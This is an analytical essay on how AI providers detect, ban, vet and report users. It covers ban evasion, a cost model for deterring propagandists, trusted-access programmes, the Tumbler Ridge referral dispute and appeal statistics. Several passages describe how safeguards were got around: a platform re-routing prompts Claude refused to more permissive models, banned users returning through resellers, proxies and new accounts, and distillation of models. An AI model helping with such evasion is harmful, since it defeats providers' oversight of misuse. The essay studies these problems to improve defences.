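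Identity checks, like checks on cloud customers, don't show who is using a reseller's account. Checks on organisations have a similar gap. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that OpenAI's check for API customers verified the organisation and not each user. Criminals also defeat identity checks in other industries. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces.

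Links between accounts can expose a user who returns under a new name. In the case of the reseller whose customer was researching the smallpox family of viruses, Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxy servers shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. But the reseller had handled tens of thousands of messages within days, so finding the link at best limited the damage.

Companies can also warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This may include possible threat actors and technical signs of an attack, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to spot and block attempts to copy their models, according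 to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

The agreement mainly covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, so a job scammer banned by one member could probably still sign up with another. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that companies are also cautious about sharing because they might be prosecuted under antitrust law for exchanging large amounts of user data or information that affects prices.

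There is very little evidence on how well any of these measures work. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says sharing has supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but doesn't give the number of users caught or attacks stopped. Anthropic doesn't report how many people failed its identity checks or how many banned users came back, and any count of returning users would include only those it detected.

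Sharing findings has had mixed results in individual cases. OpenAI's tip about the user in Kenya shows that sharing can expose misuse another company has missed. But the biology platform returned even though Anthropic had shared its findings, and its developer then changed the software so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

### What a ban costs a propagandist

A ban can still deter people if coming back is expensive enough. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates that expense for operations that produce short social media posts. It compares paying people to write the posts with paying them to review a model's drafts.

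Writing by hand costs w / L per post, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a worker writes in an hour. Musser took both figures from job adverts and press reports about Russian operations. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, giving an average cost of about $0.44 per post.

With a model, the cost of a usable post is

(w / (αL) + IC) / p

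Here α is how many times faster a worker can review a draft than write a post, IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Musser assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times faster. Across the ranges he assumed, each draft costs about 10 cents on average. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a post costs about 13 cents, and an operation that needs ten million posts saves about $3 million.

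Monitoring adds an expected cost to every draft:

expected cost = λ × P

where λ is the chance that the draft leads to a ban and P is the cost of getting back in. Musser assumed, "perhaps generously", that returning takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. If one draft in 1,000 leads to a ban, monitoring adds only about 0.7 cents per draft. Below that rate, the operator can practically ignore it. Somewhere between one draft in 100 and one in 10, the operator would do better to go back to human writers.

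Real detection rates may be far too low for this. In the invented example above, one message in 200,000 exposed an account, so an operation that sent a million messages lost about five accounts. At Musser's average penalty, replacing them would cost about $34.

### When the alternative is an open-weight model

The calculation changes if the operator can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. The operator will stay with the hosted model only while

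λ × P < (w / (αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

where p₁ is the share of usable drafts from the hosted model and p₂ the share from the open one. The right-hand side is what the operator saves by using the better model. Once bans cost more than that, the operator leaves, and better monitoring can't impose any further cost.

That maximum in the table is based on Musser's averages and applies to an operation that needs ten million posts and uses a hosted model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time.

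| Best alternative to the hosted model | Most that monitoring can cost the operation |
|---|---|
| Human writers | About $3 million |
| Open-weight model, 50% usable | About $670,000 |
| Open-weight model, 67.5% usable | About $150,000 |
| Open-weight model, 75% usable | Nothing |

An open model that is 90% as reliable therefore removes about 95% of the deterrent. Musser similarly found that monitoring would cost such an operation less than $250,000. He also gives an average of $740,000 for an open model whose drafts are usable 70% of the time, but his own formula gives about $100,000.

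Stricter identity checks are better at driving propagandists off one service than at making propaganda expensive. If a check raises the cost of returning after a ban from $7 to $200, the provider needs to catch far fewer drafts before a propagandist stops using the service. But the propagandist can still switch to the same alternative at the same price, so the check doesn't raise the maximum cost the provider can impose.

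Musser's cost model covers only the cost of producing text, and running a network of fake social media accounts may cost more. Setting up an open model also takes money and skill. Musser estimated that if an operator had to spend $600 adapting one, and the hosted provider caught one draft in 1,000, switching would save money only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Smaller operations would stay on the hosted model, where the provider can keep detecting them.

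Operators may also be slow to switch models even when it would save them money. Musser noted that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology appeared. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently by mistake, although an open model would probably have been cheaper. The biology platform's quick return to Claude may also reflect a reluctance to switch, or Claude may have been better for most of its work.

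By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading hosted ones. That gap hardly matters for short political posts. In a study that Musser cites, only two of the 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, missed the intended point. If open-weight and hosted models both now produce usable posts almost every time, monitoring hosted models can impose almost no cost on a propagandist who is willing to switch to an open-weight one.

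A delay of a few months matters much more for work that needs the newest abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. A user blocked from the leading model then loses real help until an open model catches up. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get answers only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

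How long the delay lasts depends partly on whether providers can keep out people who copy their models. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of training Qwen on Claude's reasoning, has released many Qwen models with open weights. If copying helps open models catch up, banning users from a leading model stops being useful sooner. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards don't carry over to a copy.

### Giving trusted users more

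A provider can reserve its most dangerous capabilities for people it has checked, instead of trying to recognise every bad user. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier and a more permissive Red one. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. A stolen password is therefore not enough to log in, and members can't easily share their accounts with strangers. Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI excludes some regions.

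By late 2026, Blue members could get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Red members could also get fewer refusals from the more capable Astra. Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue members, although it ran with the Blue tier's settings in OpenAI's test of defensive exploits.

In the life sciences, OpenAI approves organisations, not individuals. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI relied mainly on vetting customers beforehand, checking that each had a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model and proper control over who could use it. It didn't use automated monitors to block the model's answers in real time, but it monitors use afterwards and can restrict or revoke access.

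GPT-Rosalind became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers of access. The Research tier is for frontier biology, while the Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring. Approval for one university laboratory doesn't extend to the university's other departments.

These programmes give providers a penalty between a warning and a ban. A Daybreak member who loses trusted access keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account and all existing chats. On the invented scale used earlier, a wrongful ban did 1,000 units of harm and a correct one prevented 250, so the provider needed to be 80% sure of misuse before banning. If wrongly removing trusted access does only 200 units of harm, and correctly removing it still prevents 250 because the misuse depends on the restricted capabilities,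 the provider needs to be only about 44% sure.

Losing trusted access can also be a stronger deterrent than losing an ordinary account. A banned scammer can often open another account in an hour, but a security researcher can't easily get a new legal identity, and a laboratory can't easily become a different institution. For an organisation the penalty may be too harsh, because one employee's misuse could leave all their colleagues without a tool they depend on.

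Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that trusted programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends. But vetting has a similar problem. Several of the researchers Anthropic worried about worked for credible institutions, and some scientists may not know what their research is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive.

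Thieves also target trusted accounts. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while seeking a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but it never got access to the model.

### People who can't or won't show identification

Identity checks can shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't accept digital identity cards, student cards or temporary paper documents, so a refugee with only temporary papers could fail the check, as could someone waiting for a replacement driving licence. A journalist or dissident might have an accepted document but be afraid to connect their name to what they ask a chatbot.

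Specialist programmes also exclude some people. Independent biologists can't apply for GPT-Rosalind because applications must come from an organisation. University laboratories in the United States have their own application route, but those elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI. People rejected for Daybreak may not learn why, because OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision or overrule it.

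The main reply to objections about identity checks is that most people never have to pass one. Anthropic asks for identification only for access to certain capabilities, in routine integrity checks, or for other safety or legal reasons, and it accepts passports and national identity cards from most countries. It says that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and that it doesn't train models on it. Without checks, a provider might have to withhold dangerous capabilities from everyone, including the many defenders and scientists who can prove who they are.

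This is a good defence of Daybreak, where someone who fails the check keeps access to ordinary ChatGPT. It works less well when a provider flags an existing account and bans the user unless they show identification. A wrongly flagged user with a passport can resolve this in a few minutes, but one without acceptable documents loses the account. A provider could treat users without those documents more fairly by accepting other evidence, such as confirmation from an employer or university, or by leaving the account open with a weaker model and a low usage limit.

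## Reporting users to the police

A ban prevents harm only if the user needs the model to cause it. A scammer who loses access may have to write messages by hand, but someone with a gun who is planning a shooting can go ahead without a chatbot. The provider also stops seeing what that person writes, which may have been the only warning anyone had.

In such a case the provider can make a referral, which means telling the police what it knows. Officers can then visit the person, find out whether they have weapons, speak to their family or school and sometimes detain them.

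A referral is also much harder to reverse than a ban, because the provider can't take back what it has told the police. It also can't control whether the police phone the person, send armed officers or keep a record that affects the person's next job application.

Someone whom a provider reports to the police may never find out, unlike a banned user, who knows about the ban and can appeal. A bill before the Parliament of Canada would bar social media companies from mentioning a police report when they tell a user what they did about harmful content. That secrecy can protect an investigation, but it also stops an innocent person from correcting a mistake.

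### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best-known dispute about referrals to the police is over OpenAI's decision not to make one. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. The user's posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Lethbridge Herald (2026). Human reviewers examined the account to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because its staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

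The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people it had banned, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

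*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a Mother Jones investigation into the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT in the months before the attack. The investigation alleges that the chatbot helped her assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories. OpenAI has replied in court that the chatbot turned down her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

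Those figures support OpenAI's claim that the model often responded safely. But anyone counting refusals per account would also notice 1,800 of them. OpenAI says she complained about updates from autumn 2025 after a series of cautious answers. Some of those answers therefore came after the ban, on another account that nobody had linked to the first.

In June 2025, nearly eight months before the attack, software picked out one account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the people who reviewed it were worried enough to close it. Detection failed later, when the same person came back. The main dispute is about OpenAI's decision in June to close the account without telling anyone outside the company.

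### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account now. Under the company's newer criteria, a case can count as a risk of imminent violence even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time. This change is sensible because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot all three. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

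OpenAI had started revising the criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a report in time. Canada's government announced in March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review past cases. Any provider that lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police should also review past cases, because the people it decided not to report may still be dangerous.

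O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

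A provider can also alert people other than the police. If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent about signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation. In April it was preparing a similar feature for adults, who could name a trusted contact. A worried parent may be able to help more than a police officer and will usually frighten the user less. But these alerts work only for people who set them up beforehand, and a parent may be the person in danger, as the attacker's mother was.

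### The lawsuits

Several victims' families sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. Another 30 lawsuits followed in September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The province sued later that month over what its attorney general called the company's "failure to notify law enforcement of threats", according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026).

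Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI first argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia. On 7 December, OpenAI asked again for the cases to be dismissed, this time arguing that it has no duty to warn like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

California courts established therapists' duty to warn in the 1970s. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, because a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only an account's records. But OpenAI had already taken on part of the therapist's task when it asked its reviewers whether the account warranted a referral to the police. By 7 December, no court had decided whether the company should have called the police. The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI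 of aiding and abetting the attacker, so a ruling on the duty to warn might not resolve all their claims.

The public may soon be better able to judge the June decision. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the attacker's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. British Columbia says the attacker wrote explicit threats, while OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible and imminent planning. The conversations from before the ban should help show which description is fairer.

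In the ruling, Corley also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which it had relied on, applies to ChatGPT. The Act restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications. If other courts reach the same conclusion, the Act won't limit what a chatbot company may volunteer to the police, and users' privacy will depend more on the company's own policy.

### Canada's bill

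Canada's government has responded with Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, which would also cover large chatbot services. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which requires a credible and imminent risk. The bill sets a higher standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", for a social media company's final decision to keep an abusive image offline. A company might therefore need less evidence to report someone to the police than to keep an image off its site. The commission could still write narrower guidelines, and it would have to take privacy and freedom of expression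 into account.

Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, predicted in February that a legal standard was unlikely to "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. The wording of the bill suggests that the standard would differ more than she expected, although the bill provides for guidelines and doesn't create a duty to report. It also states that companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content.

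If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This would be far less intrusive than a referral to the police, so it could apply to many more conversations. However, it would work only if the user accepted the help, and by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had recommended professional help to the Tumbler Ridge attacker hundreds of times.

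According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, services would also have to describe how they decide to contact the police and disclose how often they do. In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had cited Tumbler Ridge in support of the bill.

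### Where to set the threshold

The main argument for a low threshold is that an earlier report might save lives. The cost rule set out earlier requires 95% certainty before referring a suspected scammer, but much less when the harm is a mass shooting. The police may also have information that the provider lacks. A violent conversation that means little to a reviewer might be significant to an officer who has already heard from the person's school.

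OpenAI's old criteria also relied on a test of imminence, a weakness that better reviewers couldn't have fixed. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that it wasn't imminent. The test makes sense for an emergency call, when officers have to decide whether to leave at once, but it works badly for someone who may become violent over several months, when there is still time for a quieter response.

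People write about killing for many reasons. A novelist may want help with a murder scene, and an employee may be venting about a manager. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be terrified by violent thoughts they have no wish to act on. A police visit could humiliate any of these people, and officers who arrive expecting an armed attacker could injure or kill them.

Some users, including people who might have accepted help, will stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot if they expect to be reported. Canadian advocates quoted by Osman (2026) warned that efforts to prevent another attack could expose intimate conversations.

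The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research group, argues that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights. It also describes reporting as a last resort that starts only when harm is imminent, and calls for more attention to how companies design their services. The criticism that reporting starts too late is right about OpenAI's old threshold, but applies less to a lower one, under which OpenAI could have alerted the police months earlier.

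To illustrate how many people each choice might affect, suppose a provider bans 2,000 users a year for violent conversations, and two of them will later attack someone.

| Whom the provider reports | Future attackers reported | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 users with the most explicit plans | 0 | 10 |
| The 100 most worrying users | 1 | 99 |
| All 2,000 users | 2 | 1,998 |

Reporting 100 users seems reasonable if the police can handle the reports carefully. Reporting all 2,000 would bring one more attacker to their attention, along with another 1,899 people who would never have hurt anyone. With that many reports, the police might also spend too little time on the two about attackers.

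A report doesn't guarantee that the police will prevent the attack. If the police succeeded in one case out of four, the middle option would take about 400 reports for each attack prevented. Nobody knows what the police would have done if the Tumbler Ridge attacker had been reported to them in June 2025, or whether it would have prevented the attack.

One case is therefore a poor guide to the threshold. Everyone now reads the June account knowing what happened later, so each violent message looks like a warning. The reviewers had to judge it alongside other violent conversations, most of which probably led to no violence. In the example, if the provider reported only the ten users with explicit plans, its decisions not to report the two attackers would later look like obvious mistakes, but the public would never see the other 1,988 conversations it chose not to report.

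Judging a threshold fairly would require knowing what happened to everyone near it, including the people the provider didn't report. When OpenAI described its procedure in April, it didn't say how many people it refers to the police. The disclosures in Canada's bill would supply that number, but without the results of the police visits, nobody could tell how many were justified.

The lawsuits may also push providers towards reporting too many people. A provider that fails to report an attacker can face years of litigation and bad publicity. If it reports a harmless novelist, the novelist suffers most of the harm and may not know whom to blame. A legal duty to warn would strengthen this incentive unless the law also penalised careless reports.

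OpenAI was right to stop requiring a target, a means and a time before reporting a user to the police, but the evidence doesn't support a rule that every violent conversation must be reported.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Providers have far less discretion about reporting child sexual abuse material. US law requires them to report apparent cases they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes reports to the police. Canada also requires companies that provide internet services to report such material.

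Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 as the number of reports the company sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026.

| How Anthropic classifies the report | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image or video | 12,614 | 84% |
| New material found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |

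These categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254 reports.

Most of the reports came from hash matching. Software converts an uploaded file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse material. Some kinds of hash match only identical copies, while others can also match resized or slightly altered ones. The provider can do this without keeping its own collection of illegal images.

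Matching uploads against known abuse images can give strong evidence even when such images are very rare. Suppose users upload 100 million images, of which 1,000 are known abuse images. If the software finds all 1,000 and wrongly matches one in every 10 million of the others, it produces about ten false matches, so about 99% of its matches are correct. Classifiers that judge violent language are far less accurate, because no one has a list of sentences that only a future killer would write.

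A strict rule for reporting known images is also easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a prediction. Possessing such an image is generally a crime whatever the user plans to do next, and someone has already confirmed what it shows. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, had to judge from a person's words what she might do months later. A law can require providers to report every known image without causing many mistaken reports, but a law requiring them to report all violent language would cause a great many.

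Even a correct match doesn't prove who uploaded the file, so investigators still have to find out. The report goes first to NCMEC, a specialised organisation. Reports about violence might cause less harm if they also went first to people trained to assess threats, who could then decide whether to involve the police.

Matching can't find new material either, so Anthropic also uses a classifier. The classifier's 2,018 reports are more prone to error than the matches. For example, it might mistake a photograph that a parent took to show a doctor a child's rash for abuse. The 193 reports in the last category probably involved decisions most like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, since recognising grooming or an imminent risk to a child can require judging what someone intends.

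## Wrongful blocks and appeals

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic cited policy violations but didn't say which terms Belo had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and many news outlets covered the story.

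Belo got its accounts back after about 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* points out that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have corrected the mistake as quickly without the bad publicity.

### What a blocked user loses

A block interrupts work that depends on the model and can also remove access to work the user has already done. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber of more than three years describes losing over 30 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) and 15 agents in July 2026. A computer science student wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that a ban had cut off access to debugging sessions, discussions of papers and experiment notes. Both posts give only the user's side.

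OpenAI has admitted some mistakes, however. On 5 June 2026, the day the student lost access, it announced that it had restored users it had incorrectly suspended. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the notice, records that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. The student was still waiting days later. In late June OpenAI apologised to another user for an incorrect deactivation. That user wrote in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* that the account was back but had reverted from a paid subscription to the free plan.

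A mistaken ban on an organisation affects many people at once, and they may not realise that they share the problem. At one agricultural technology company, about 70 people received emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme recalls searching their own recent activity for a cause, because each email linked to a personal appeal form, before learning from colleagues that the ban covered everyone. The company's administrators had received no warning either.

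The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions the risk of relying on a single provider. A company can reduce that risk by keeping an account with a second provider and storing its own copies of important work, but few individuals will do this for a chatbot they use every day.

### Who is most exposed

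Security researchers and biologists aren't the only people whose ordinary behaviour can look suspicious.

| User | What may look suspicious | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | Requests that resemble attacks | Permission to test the system in question |
| Biologist | Questions about viruses or toxins | Confirmation from a laboratory |
| Traveller or VPN user | Logins from several countries | Proof of where they live |
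| Person who shares a device or network | A link to an account the provider has banned | A separate payment history and different use |
| Very heavy user | Activity that looks automated | An explanation of the project |

One person may fall into several of these groups. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a ChatGPT subscriber who belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme and logged in with a physical security key. OpenAI deactivated the account in November 2026. The user suspected the cause was connecting through VPN servers in different regions, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. OpenAI linked another subscriber's account to one it had closed earlier, but that subscriber denied ever having used a second account.

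Identity checks can cause similar problems. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after showing Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, a rule meant to prevent use of Claude in Russia also blocked someone who no longer lived there.

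In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, the developer vrbarros described being suspended after keeping several chats open at once in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. vrbarros thought an automated system had mistaken this heavy use for a bot's activity. A reply on Google's forum said the company was rolling out a "system-wide automated unban" for affected accounts. One faulty detector can evidently block many people at once, and a provider can sometimes unblock them all without waiting for individual appeals.

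### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes the numbers of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. The figures below come from its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
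| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. The figures don't show whether it made more mistakes or its reviewers became better at recognising them.

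The success rate for appeals may also be an underestimate. Anthropic counts appeals when users file them, and some of those from June were probably still undecided at the end of the month. Anthropic's undated help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, says that replies are taking longer than normal. If Anthropic had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals, 14% of those decided would have succeeded.

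### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Neither share is the false positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the numbers of legitimate users and wrongful bans, which Anthropic does not publish.

The number of overturned bans is a poor measure of how many bans were wrongful, because most banned users never appeal. In early 2026 there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but an innocent person with a free account may also switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

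Many bans also have nothing to do with misuse. Anthropic's 2026 figures include accounts that broke its rules on supported countries, without giving a separate total for them. Its 2025 updates on the earlier periods mentioned only violations of the usage policy, so the later totals may cover more kinds of ban. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic was closing accounts that got around its regional restrictions, which may explain part of the increase. If most of the 11.4 million bans were for fake accounts or location, the error rate among people banned for misuse could be much higher than the very low share of overturned bans suggests.

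Finally, Anthropic judges its own decisions. A company that rejected every appeal would report that none of its bans had been overturned.

The 42,000 overturned bans are of little use for estimating how many users were wrongly banned, because the estimate depends on how many of those users appeal and how often they win. The next table gives estimates for different values of both, assuming that all 42,000 bans were wrongful.

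| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Total wrongful bans | Share of the 11.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.7 million | 15% |

All three rows are consistent with what Anthropic has published.

A random audit would narrow this range. The provider would take a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, and have people who took no part in the original decisions review them. If they found 30 wrongful bans in a sample of 1,000, about 3% of all bans would be wrong, give or take one percentage point. For 11.4 million bans, that would be about 342,000 accounts. If the service had 100 million legitimate accounts, the false positive rate for the half-year would be about 0.34%.

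The auditors should take a separate sample for each reason for banning. If 95% of bans were for fake accounts, a single sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 bans for misuse. The auditors would also need to contact some users, because an account's records may not show why a person asked for something. Outside auditors would be more credible than the provider's own staff, who may share the assumptions behind the original decision.

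### Figures from other companies

OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish comparable worldwide totals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for child safety reports and government requests, but not for bans or appeals. When users complained about a wave of bans in November 2026, OpenAI didn't publish a total or a specific explanation, according to another Chinese report, 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

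OpenAI publishes separate figures for the EU, including data on complaints. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against one piece of content, so its suspension figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's bans. OpenAI's report on 2024 describes how it trains and checks its reviewers but gives no error rate for account bans.

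More figures exist for large social media and shopping services. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that services that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The share ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Many of these complaints concern a single post or product listing, so Anthropic's lower rate of 10.6% isn't evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

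Maynard also found that when users took a dispute to an independent body, 85.5% of decisions went against the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that this rate may be high because of default decisions. The centre, which reviews decisions by six social media services, finds for the user by default if a company doesn't supply the disputed content. Counting these default decisions, it ruled against companies in 88% of cases. Where it could review the content, the figure was 59%, and for account suspensions it was 35%.

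That 35% comes from fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions that the centre received. In most of the others, the companies could not or would not provide the content. The figure is still the closest thing here to an outside check on account bans, and it suggests that a substantial minority of the disputed suspensions were wrong. People who pursue a complaint that far probably have stronger cases than most banned users, so the share of all suspensions that were wrong may be much lower.

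### The University of Chicago study

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, examined how 14 AI tools for text and images described their moderation. They read 51 web pages in late 2024, including terms of service and help pages. The rules on forbidden content were extensive but scattered. Only five of the 14 tools clearly explained how to appeal, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or images. One image generator told users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

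The team then searched Reddit for discussions of creative work with six of the tools, kept 1,123 posts and analysed some of them. Users gave many examples of filters stopping plainly malicious requests. But according to a University of Chicago summary, fiction writers ran into blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and identical requests sometimes got different results. Explanations were often generic and appeals could be very slow. One user reported not using the tool because they were "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings".

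People who post about moderation on Reddit are more likely to have had a bad experience, so the study can't show how often legitimate requests fail. It does show that some people stop using a tool for fear of a warning, a harm that ban statistics don't include. The researchers recommend clearer policies, more useful explanations and milder measures, such as warnings instead of blocks where possible.

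### A fair procedure, step by step

The provider should tell the user what it has blocked, for how long and how to appeal. If it suspends a whole organisation, it should tell the administrators too. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users. This matters because OpenAI asks users to appeal through a link in the notification email, although it also offers a form for those who can't find the email. The cybersecurity subscriber described by 凤凰网 saw an error code and received no email.

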